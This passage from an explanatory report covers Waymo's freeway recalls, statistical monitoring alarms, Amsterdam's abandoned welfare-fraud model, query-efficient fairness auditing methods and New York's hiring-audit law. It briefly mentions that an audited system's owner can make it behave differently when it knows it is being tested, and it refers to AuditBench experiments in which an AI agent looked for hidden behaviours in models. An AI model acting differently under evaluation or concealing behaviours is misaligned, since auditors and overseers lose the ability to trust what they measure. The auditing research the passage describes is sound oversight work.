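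The June update was meant to correct both faults and to slow a car down whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall documents list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

The next day a Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them. This was the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo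 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

In a traffic break, police officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to clear the road ahead for an accident or debris. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one for the first time and slowing down without knowing what it was, because police who swerve in front of traffic don't want anyone to pass. A driver can work this out without knowing a rule about traffic breaks. Unlike the car wash puzzle, the situation was not designed to mislead a machine.

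The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A car had been obeying an officer directing traffic when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. On 30 November, the only remedy for the closed-lane problem was still to stay off freeways.

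The June update wasn't enough to stop the entries, and the filings don't show whether it prevented many or none. They list 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. These counts are hard to compare because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and neither filing gives the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

### How the cars can also be safer than people

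Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Waymo's analysis in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The recalls don't contradict this figure because it is an average, and cars spend most of their time in ordinary traffic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, ten of them in construction zones, and that robotaxis covering the same distance have 180. Even if 50 of those 180 were in construction zones, five times the human number, the robotaxis would still have 82% fewer crashes overall. Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are worse than people in construction zones, but we couldn't rule it out from the average alone.

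The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. Waymo says the closed-lane events of October and November involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes, however close a car came to a road worker. The events also happened after the period the analysis covers.

Every Waymo with the same software may make the same mistake, so the June recall covered 3,871 vehicles although the filing describes only 13 entries. The shared software also means that one successful update fixes all the cars. A low crash rate is a good reason to allow robotaxis in general, but a regulator deciding about freeways needs to know how they behave around closures.

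### The rule of three

After an update, an operator may see no failures for a while and want to know how reassuring this is. If each trip independently has a probability *p* of a failure, the chance of *n* trips without one is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3*. For small values of *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly *−p*, so

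*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million trips after a million trips without a failure. At 500,000 trips a week, slightly fewer than Fortune reports for Waymo, that still allows up to 1.5 failures a week. Lowering the bound to one a week would take 1.5 million trips without a failure, or three weeks of driving.

The calculation assumes that trips are independent, but Waymo's failures were not independent. The 13 failures in the June filing happened on only three days, because several cars with the same software reached the same kind of closure and made the same mistake. A million trips made while few lanes were closed are a much weaker test than the formula implies.

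Conditions also have to stay the same for the bound to hold. Suppose one trip in 1,000 meets a closed lane. A million trips without a failure then include about 1,000 encounters with closed lanes, which gives a bound of three failures per 1,000 encounters. If road works become four times as common the following month, the cars meet 2,000 closures a week instead of 500, and the bound rises from 1.5 failures a week to six. An operator should therefore count encounters with the hazard as well as trips.

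### How monitoring works

Monitoring means measuring a system continuously, which can reveal that it has become worse sooner than waiting for complaints. For example, a city could monitor a model that flags benefit applications for investigation.

For each case, the city first has to log the application as the model received it, the score, the threshold, the model version, and what the staff and investigators later decided. The version matters because a failure may begin with a particular release, as it did with the school buses. To look for bias, the city also needs applicants' sex or nationality, which it can store separately from the model's inputs.

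Next the city chooses a measure that reflects the harm it cares about, such as the share of flagged applications in which investigators find nothing wrong. It might accept 50% but want to know quickly if the share rises to 60%.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this because it allows for only one look at the data. If the city ran a new test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. It needs an alarm that stays valid however often someone checks it. One way to build one is to keep a running score:

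1. Start the score at 1.
2. Whenever an investigation finds nothing wrong, multiply the score by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2.
3. Whenever an investigation finds a real problem, multiply it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.
4. Raise the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

Each multiplier compares how likely the result would be at 60% with how likely it would be at 50%. If the true share is 50%, the average multiplier is half of 1.2 plus half of 0.8, which is 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20, even if someone checks it after every case indefinitely. If the true share is 60%, the score reaches 20 after about 150 cases on average.

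This alarm reacts more slowly after a good record. After 300 cases at 50%, the score will typically be about 0.002, and if the model then deteriorates, the alarm will take about 450 more cases to go off instead of 150. This delay matters because of drift, the change in a system's performance as the people it deals with or the conditions around it change. To catch drift sooner, the city can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With resets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the city should set a higher threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 cases apart on average.

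A separate score for each group can detect bias. With ten groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the original threshold from 20 to 200.

All of this requires outcomes, which often arrive late. An investigation may take months, and the easy cases may finish first. The city shouldn't count unfinished cases as correct, or the newest flags will always look best. It can compare each month's applications with earlier months' at the same age, such as six months after the flag. Meanwhile, it can monitor the inputs and the flags. A sudden rise in the share of women flagged is a reason to check the model before the outcomes arrive, though it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

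Other outcomes are never observed, because investigators don't normally look at the applications that the model passes. The usual solution is to investigate a random sample of them. Suppose the model passes 4,500 applications, and the city investigates 225 of these and finds problems in nine. Each sampled application represents 20, so the model probably passed about 180 applications with problems, although an estimate based on only nine cases is rough. Sampling also requires the city to investigate people whom nobody suspects, which it may be trying to avoid.

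### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations and more of them justified. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no evidence of wrongdoing.

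The project was about as transparent as such a project can be. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model closely related to the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city consulted outside experts and gave the journalists several versions of the model.

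The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigation across groups. In the first bias test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Removing nationality and sex from the inputs had not eliminated these differences. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

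To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases with serious errors counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. In the journalists' analysis, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

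From April to July 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on real applications, with an employee checking each application it flagged. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The first test had found a bias against men, so the bias had reversed sometime between that test and the pilot. The city concluded that the model was still neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

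The reason the pilot differed from the tests is harder to establish. The test data came from people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot scored everyone who applied, and this likely contributed to the difference. Reweighting by nationality can also shift errors between men and women, because it changes which characteristics the model relies on. A pilot of a few months produces few confirmed errors per group, so chance may account for part of the change.

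Rotterdam told journalists it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam could inspect its model and had corrected the bias it found, but it learned only from the pilot that the correction hadn't carried over to real applicants.

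## How much an auditor can establish from a limited number of queries

Amsterdam's pilot produced so few confirmed errors per group that chance could explain part of the change in bias. An outside auditor with black-box access has a similar problem, because they need a query to see each decision, and the owner may charge for queries or limit them.

### How many decisions a comparison takes

Suppose a system approves 60% of men, and an auditor wants to find out whether it approves only 55% of women. The number of decisions they need depends on the significance level (the chance of a false alarm, usually 5%) and the power (the chance of detecting a real gap, usually 80%). For the z-test used on decision records, the auditor needs about this many decisions from each group:

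*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two selection rates, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For rates of 60% and 55%, *n* is about 1,530.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a fall from 60% to 57.5% takes about 6,100 decisions per group. Detecting a fall to 48%, where the impact ratio is 0.8, takes about 270. An auditor limited to 600 queries will therefore probably detect a gap as large as the four-fifths rule allows, but will usually miss a gap of five points.

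The number of decisions needed grows quickly when the auditor compares combinations of attributes. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, which require about 61,000 decisions at 1,530 each. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests raises the requirement to about 3,200 decisions per combination, or 129,000 in all. Real applicants are also spread unevenly across the combinations. If one combination makes up 0.5% of applicants, an auditor who relies on ordinary records needs about 306,000 applications to get 1,530 from that combination. An auditor who can choose which cases to submit doesn't need the extra applications, provided they have enough suitable cases.

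### Fair on each attribute, unfair on their combinations

Checking one attribute at a time is much cheaper, but it can miss severe bias. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the approval rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
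| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can reject every Black woman and every white man and still show no gap in an audit by race alone or by sex alone. The language models that scored Black men's résumés lower and Black women's higher showed a milder version of this pattern.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no attribute, so 20 attributes make more than a million. Kearns and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. This is possible because their measure gives less weight to small groups:

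*violation = group's share of the population × gap between its selection rate and the overall rate*

For Black women in the table, the violation is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. But if a system approves half of all applicants and rejects everyone in a group that makes up one in 1,000, the violation is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005. An audit that tolerates violations up to 0.01 would pass this system. The figure of 61,000 is higher because it is for an audit that protects every combination equally, however few people belong to it.

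### Searching for the worst-treated group

Even with enough data, the auditor has to find any group the system is biased against. Checking 40 combinations of attributes is easy, but checking every group that 20 or more attributes can define soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to the learning problem of predicting the system's decisions from people's protected attributes alone.

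If a system treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to the group helps predict the system's decisions. In the table above, the rule "reject Black women and approve everyone else" predicts 75% of decisions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, when the system approves half of all applicants, any rule that predicts better than guessing identifies a group that the system treats differently.

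Searching for badly treated groups is as hard in the worst case as agnostic learning, which means finding the best rule of a given type even if no rule fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no algorithm can solve either problem efficiently on every dataset, even for simple rules such as "Black, female and over 50". The theorem proves only that difficult datasets exist, and real data may be easier.

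In practice, auditors can use a heuristic, a method that often works but has no guarantee. They train an ordinary model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes and check which group it identifies. They can then confirm the result by counting the decisions for that group, preferably in new data. If the model identifies no group, a badly treated one may still exist. For example, a linear regression with separate terms for race and sex would miss the pattern in the table above, because neither attribute predicts the decisions by itself. Adding a term for the combination would reveal it.

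Kearns and colleagues tried a regression heuristic on a model that predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. The heuristic searched for groups of communities, defined by 18 mostly racial attributes, with unusual false positive rates. The researchers then adjusted the model to reduce the gap and searched again, for thousands of rounds. The resulting models ranged from one with a 12% error rate and a fairness violation of 0.025 to one with a 21% error rate and no violation that the heuristic could find. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong about 30% of the time. The researchers measured fairness on the same data they used for training, so the results may not hold for other communities.

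### Choosing the next query from earlier answers

The sample sizes above assume the auditor picks cases at random within each group. The number of queries needed to estimate the gap between two groups to within a margin *ε* is then proportional to 1 ÷ *ε*². If selection rates are near 50%, an auditor who wants 95% confidence needs about 770 decisions per group for a margin of five percentage points and about 4,800 for a margin of two.

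Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked whether an auditor could use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers, which is called active auditing. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is above a secret cutoff, and there are 1,000 possible cutoffs. The auditor submits an applicant with an income in the middle of the range, and the answer rules out half of the cutoffs. Repeating this with the remaining cutoffs finds the right one within ten queries. If the auditor has a list of typical applicants' incomes, they can then calculate the approval rates for men and women without any more queries. Ten queries are enough, rather than thousands, because the auditor already knew what kind of rule the bank used.

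For more complicated models, the auditor starts with every model in a known family and proceeds as follows:

1. Among the candidates that agree with all the answers so far, find the ones with the largest and smallest gaps between groups.
2. If those two gaps differ by no more than 2*ε*, stop and report the midpoint. The true gap can't be more than *ε* away.
3. Otherwise, choose the query that leaves the least work in the worst case, discard the candidates that disagree with the answer, and repeat.

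Yan and Zhang proved that no method without random choices can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. They also proved that finding the best next query can take an impractical amount of computation, so they designed a faster, randomised method that needs somewhat more queries.

Active auditing doesn't always save queries. Yan and Zhang proved that for linear models whose inputs follow a normal distribution, the number of queries needed is roughly the number of features or 1 ÷ *ε*², whichever is smaller. If the margin *ε* is two percentage points, 1 ÷ *ε*² is 2,500, so an auditor can save many queries on a model with 20 features but few or none on one with 10,000. Yan and Zhang proved a similar limit for some other complex families of models, so their results don't guarantee any savings on a large neural network.

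### Fewer queries to a language model

Experiments suggest that active auditing can still save queries on language models. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (*Audit Me If You Can*, 2026) couldn't list every possible language model, so they used two copies of BERT, a small language model, to stand in for the candidates. They trained both copies to reproduce the audited system's answers so far, while making the gap between groups as large as possible in one copy and as small as possible in the other. They then queried the system with the texts on which the copies disagreed most, and repeated the process.

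The gap in these experiments was the difference between two groups in AUC, which measures how well a system ranks cases. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target, compared with random sampling that balances the groups.

| Audited system | Target error | Active auditing | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
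| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, 41-fold, comes from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased. It was also a version of BERT, which probably made it easier for the copies to imitate. The fivefold saving on GPT-4.1-mini is a better guide to auditing a commercial model. At the looser target, active auditing saved less than a third of the queries, and an error of 0.05 would be larger than the true gap of between 0.02 and 0.045.

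Active auditing also did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries to GPT-4.1-mini. The auditor is supposed to use the distance between the two copies' gaps to judge how uncertain the estimate is. This distance was less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini than for the hate speech classifier, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee when the copies and the audited model are built differently. The method also takes a lot of computing power because the auditor has to keep retraining the copies.

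### Learning only the difference between groups

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) offers a method with a mathematical guarantee. The auditor tries to learn only how the system's decisions differ between groups, which can be easier than learning the whole model.

The auditor submits one person from each group, and the owner reveals only the difference between the decisions. With a man and a woman, the answer is 1 if the system approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. If the system approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the average answer is 0.1 however the auditor pairs them. A bias probe is a function that predicts these answers. For two groups, the algorithm works like this:

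1. Start with all the probes that could describe the owner's model.
2. Draw a man and a woman at random from a pool of typical applicants.
3. If all the remaining probes predict the same answer for this pair, move on without a query.
4. If they disagree, query the pair and discard every probe that was wrong.
5. After a set number of pairs, use any remaining probe to estimate the gap and to show where it is largest, for instance among applicants with several previous arrests.

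Step 3 saves the queries. Ajarra and Basu proved an upper bound on how many remain. To find a probe that is wrong on at most a share *ε* of pairs, with a chance of failure of at most *δ*, the auditor draws

*m = (D + ln(4/δ)) ÷ ε*

pairs and needs to query at most about

*1.72 × s × ln(2.72m ÷ s) + ln(2/δ) + 1*

of them. *D*, the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, measures how varied the candidate probes are. The multi-star number, *s*, measures how many pairs the auditor may have to check individually. It is the size of the largest set of pairs in which, for each pair, some probe differs from a reference probe on that pair and nowhere else. The auditor can't rule out such a probe without querying its pair.

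Suppose *D* and *s* are both 10 and *δ* is 5%. For an error rate of 1%, the auditor draws 1,439 pairs and queries about 107 of them. For an error rate of 0.1%, they draw ten times as many pairs but query only about 147. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, so the actual numbers could be several times higher. A probe that is wrong on 1% of pairs changes the estimated gap by at most two percentage points. Estimating the gap to within that margin by random sampling would take about 4,800 queries per group. If *s* is infinite, the bound rises to the full number of pairs drawn, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the auditor can query fewer pairs than they draw.

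The guarantee requires one of the candidate probes to match the model exactly, so in practice the auditor has to know what family of models the owner uses. The pool must also resemble the people the system makes decisions about. Finally, the owner must answer truthfully, but an owner who knows the test can behave differently under it.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on models they trained themselves, using public data on criminal defendants (the COMPAS data), borrowers and students. After 1,000 queries, the method's estimates were generally much closer to the true gap than those from random sampling or from trying to reconstruct the whole model. Ajarra and Basu report the error after a given number of queries, not the number of queries saved, so they give no figure equivalent to the fivefold one for GPT-4.1-mini.

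In one test on the COMPAS data, the error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are far smaller than any gap that would matter, which suggests that the candidates included a nearly perfect match. An auditor of a commercial system can't count on having one.

The method is also meant to make it harder for auditors to copy a company's model. Ajarra and Basu proved that, in the worst case, it is computationally hard to find a small set of these queries that would identify the model. But the protection is only partial, because when decisions are yes-or-no, an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions.

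### When the model changes after the audit

An audit describes the version of the model that the auditor queried. A later version may give the same answers to every audited query but treat people the audit did not cover differently than the audited version did.

In an example adapted from Yan and Zhang, every version of a system rejects all men, and an auditor wants to estimate what share of 1,000 women it approves. About 16 random queries are enough to estimate this share to within 25 percentage points. But to guarantee that the estimate also holds for any later version that gives the same answers to those queries, the auditor has to query at least 500 women, because the new version could change its decision about every woman the auditor didn't query.

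Keeping the audited answers fixed also burdens the model's owner. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, January 2026) objects that the queries needed for such a guarantee can practically determine the whole model, which prevents any meaningful update. A lender may have good reason to update its model, for example if a volatile market has made the old one inaccurate.

One proposal is to require only the audited property to stay fixed when the owner replaces the model. For group fairness, this property is the gap in selection rates, so the new model can make different decisions about individuals as long as the gap stays the same within a set margin. The owner must tell the auditor which class of models the replacement will come from, but the auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the original was. Both models are measured on the same population, so the theory doesn't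 cover a change in who applies.

The auditor takes a random sample of the original model's decisions and looks for models in the declared class that have the same gap. A weak audit requires finding only one such model, and a strong audit requires finding all of them.

Ajarra and Basu proved that the number of decisions needed for a weak audit depends on the statistical parity dimension, or SP dimension, of the declared class. The SP dimension measures how many different patterns of treatment between groups the class can produce. Suppose each model separates approved from rejected applicants with a straight line on a graph of two features. For two women and one man whose points don't lie on one line, the models can approve any of the eight possible combinations of people. These combinations produce only five different gaps between the women's and the man's approval rates, because the women's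 rate can be 0%, 50% or 100% and the man's 0% or 100%. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of five, about 2.3. The VC dimension, the usual measure of how hard a class is to learn, is 3.

An auditor needs a number of decisions at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by *ε*², and a number larger by only a logarithmic factor is enough. If the SP dimension is infinite, no number is enough. The upper bound on the number needed also rises when the sample is unbalanced, and is 2.8 times as high when one group makes up 10% of the sample as when the groups are equal in size.

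These theorems show how the required number of decisions grows, but they are not much use for planning an audit. Taken at face value, the upper bound for the straight-line models is about 2.5 million decisions for a margin of five points, even with equal groups.

In tests on real data, Ajarra and Basu needed far fewer decisions. They trained one logistic regression on the COMPAS data and another on student data, then considered replacing each with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 on the student data. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the errors stayed below 0.5 points, which doesn't fit these figures. They searched only a finite sample of possible replacements, because searching an infinite class is generally impractical.

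After such an audit, someone still has to check that the model the owner installs is one the auditor approved. Measuring the gap again may be simpler. This takes about 770 decisions per group for a margin of five points, and the owner doesn't have to declare a class of models in advance. But the auditor must still have access to the system after the update.

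## What surveys of mandatory bias audits found

An auditor can measure a gap between groups only if the owner of a system shares the system's decisions or lets the auditor run it. Pymetrics did so voluntarily, but few companies have a reason to. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to compel companies to do so when it began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. The resulting audits are useful evidence on whether requiring audits exposes bias.

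### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for jobs or promotions in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the latest results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool and what it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

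The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median as its selection rate. This can hide a gap, because employers often set a much higher cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test, and the men's scores follow the same bell curve as the women's but average slightly higher. If 540 men and 460 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 200, about 117 will be men and 83 women, a ratio of 0.71, but the published ratio would still be 0.85.

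The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

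Audits under Local Law 144 don't have to consider age, disability or pregnancy, and they can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law places no duties on the vendors that build most of these tools. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under discrimination law. The fines, of up to $1,500 per violation per day, are for failing to audit, publish or notify.

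### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched, as job applicants would, for audits and notices from 391 employers. They had up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Eleven had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

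The resulting figure of 5% is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, though Galdón-Clavell describes them as "covered employers". An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool is exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it posted somewhere obscure or chose not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

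The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios. Only nine of the ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. (Wright and colleagues also give the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match these counts.)

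### The contents of 116 audits

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They searched for 18 months and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools or positions. The city kept no public register, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports for 2023. The law requires a new audit every year unless the employer stops using the tool.

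Just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, even though almost every ratio was above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. A full audit has 23: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. Three of these are always 1, because the group with the highest selection rate in each breakdown is compared with itself. If each of the other 20 independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one that did.

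All of the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, the tool favoured a white group over a non-white one by enough to breach the four-fifths rule. The others had no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, since the figures the law requires don't include a significance test.

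The law made some employers publish unfavourable figures, but many auditors didn't follow its formula. Under that formula, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. Usually the auditor had excluded some groups when choosing the comparison group. Leaving out the group with the highest selection rate raises every other group's ratio, which can turn a failing result into a passing one.

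### The city's checks

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

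The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. One company could account for several of them, and a violation of the audit rules doesn't mean that a tool was biased. The review also can't show how many employers hid an audit or never commissioned one, because all 32 companies had published results. The department had found these companies in publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works.

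The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but its account of the 32 companies matches DLA Piper's.

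### Why the published results look good

Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them is documented, but it is harder to show that they use it to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed an audit with low ratios from its website before their search began. The employer didn't answer their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to publish it. Some auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. The auditors have seen unpublished results, but outsiders can't check their claims.

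Employers have an incentive to hide bad results. A single violation that lasts a year costs at most $547,500, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff. Legal protection for employers that publish would reduce this incentive, but it could also deprive applicants of evidence. Some employers do publish bad results, since 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found contained at least one low ratio.

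Missing data are well documented. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, most applicants had not. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not how the tool treated them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. If *x* applicants have no recorded race, the true selection rate of a group lies between two extremes:

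*selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)*

The lowest estimate assumes that all the applicants with missing demographic data belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.91, and another 60 applicants didn't state their race. If all 60 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 31% to 69%, and the ratio from 0.57 to 1.25, depending on how many of the 60 the tool selected.

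On this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. These calculations show that some audits can't rule out a ratio below 0.8, but they don't show that the true ratios were lower than the published ones.

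Auditors can also pool data from different jobs and employers, and in the pymetrics records this pooling concealed adverse impact. An employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers often can't tell. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appear to include results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting carried out all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues noticed this duplication. Outsiders can't separate the pooled figures, so they can't tell whether the figures hide bias against applicants to a particular employer.

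The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores differ between groups only by chance, whatever the real tool does, so good results from these audits are not evidence that the tool is unbiased.

### What auditors can see

Local Law 144 doesn't entitle auditors to any particular access, and some told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that even black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit (reported by Gerchick and colleagues and by Galdón-Clavell). They distinguish three levels of access. The examples in the last column come from cases described earlier.

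| Access | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | A model that changes its decision when only the applicant's name changes |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activations as well | A model that treats the name of a college as a sign of race |
| Outside-the-box | How developers built the system and how an organisation uses it | A model that predicts the cost of care when the hospital wants to know who is sick |

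Companies often resist white-box access because they regard their models as trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues describe a compromise, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any test they like on the model through a remote connection but never see its weights. This would overcome much of the secrecy around commercial systems.

More access doesn't guarantee better results. In the AuditBench experiments, black-box tools helped an AI agent most in finding hidden behaviours, and white-box tools sometimes made it less successful. Outside-the-box access has a stronger record in hiring and healthcare. Obermeyer and colleagues relied on it to find the bias in the hospital system, and Galdón-Clavell relied on it to find the gaps between men and women in Barcelona.

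### Europe's duty to monitor systems in use

A yearly audit can miss changes that happen between audits. The European Union's AI Act therefore also requires continuous monitoring of high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring software. Under Article 72, as Galdón-Clavell summarises it, the provider must collect, document and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The provider must follow a written plan for this monitoring.

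The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product safety laws.

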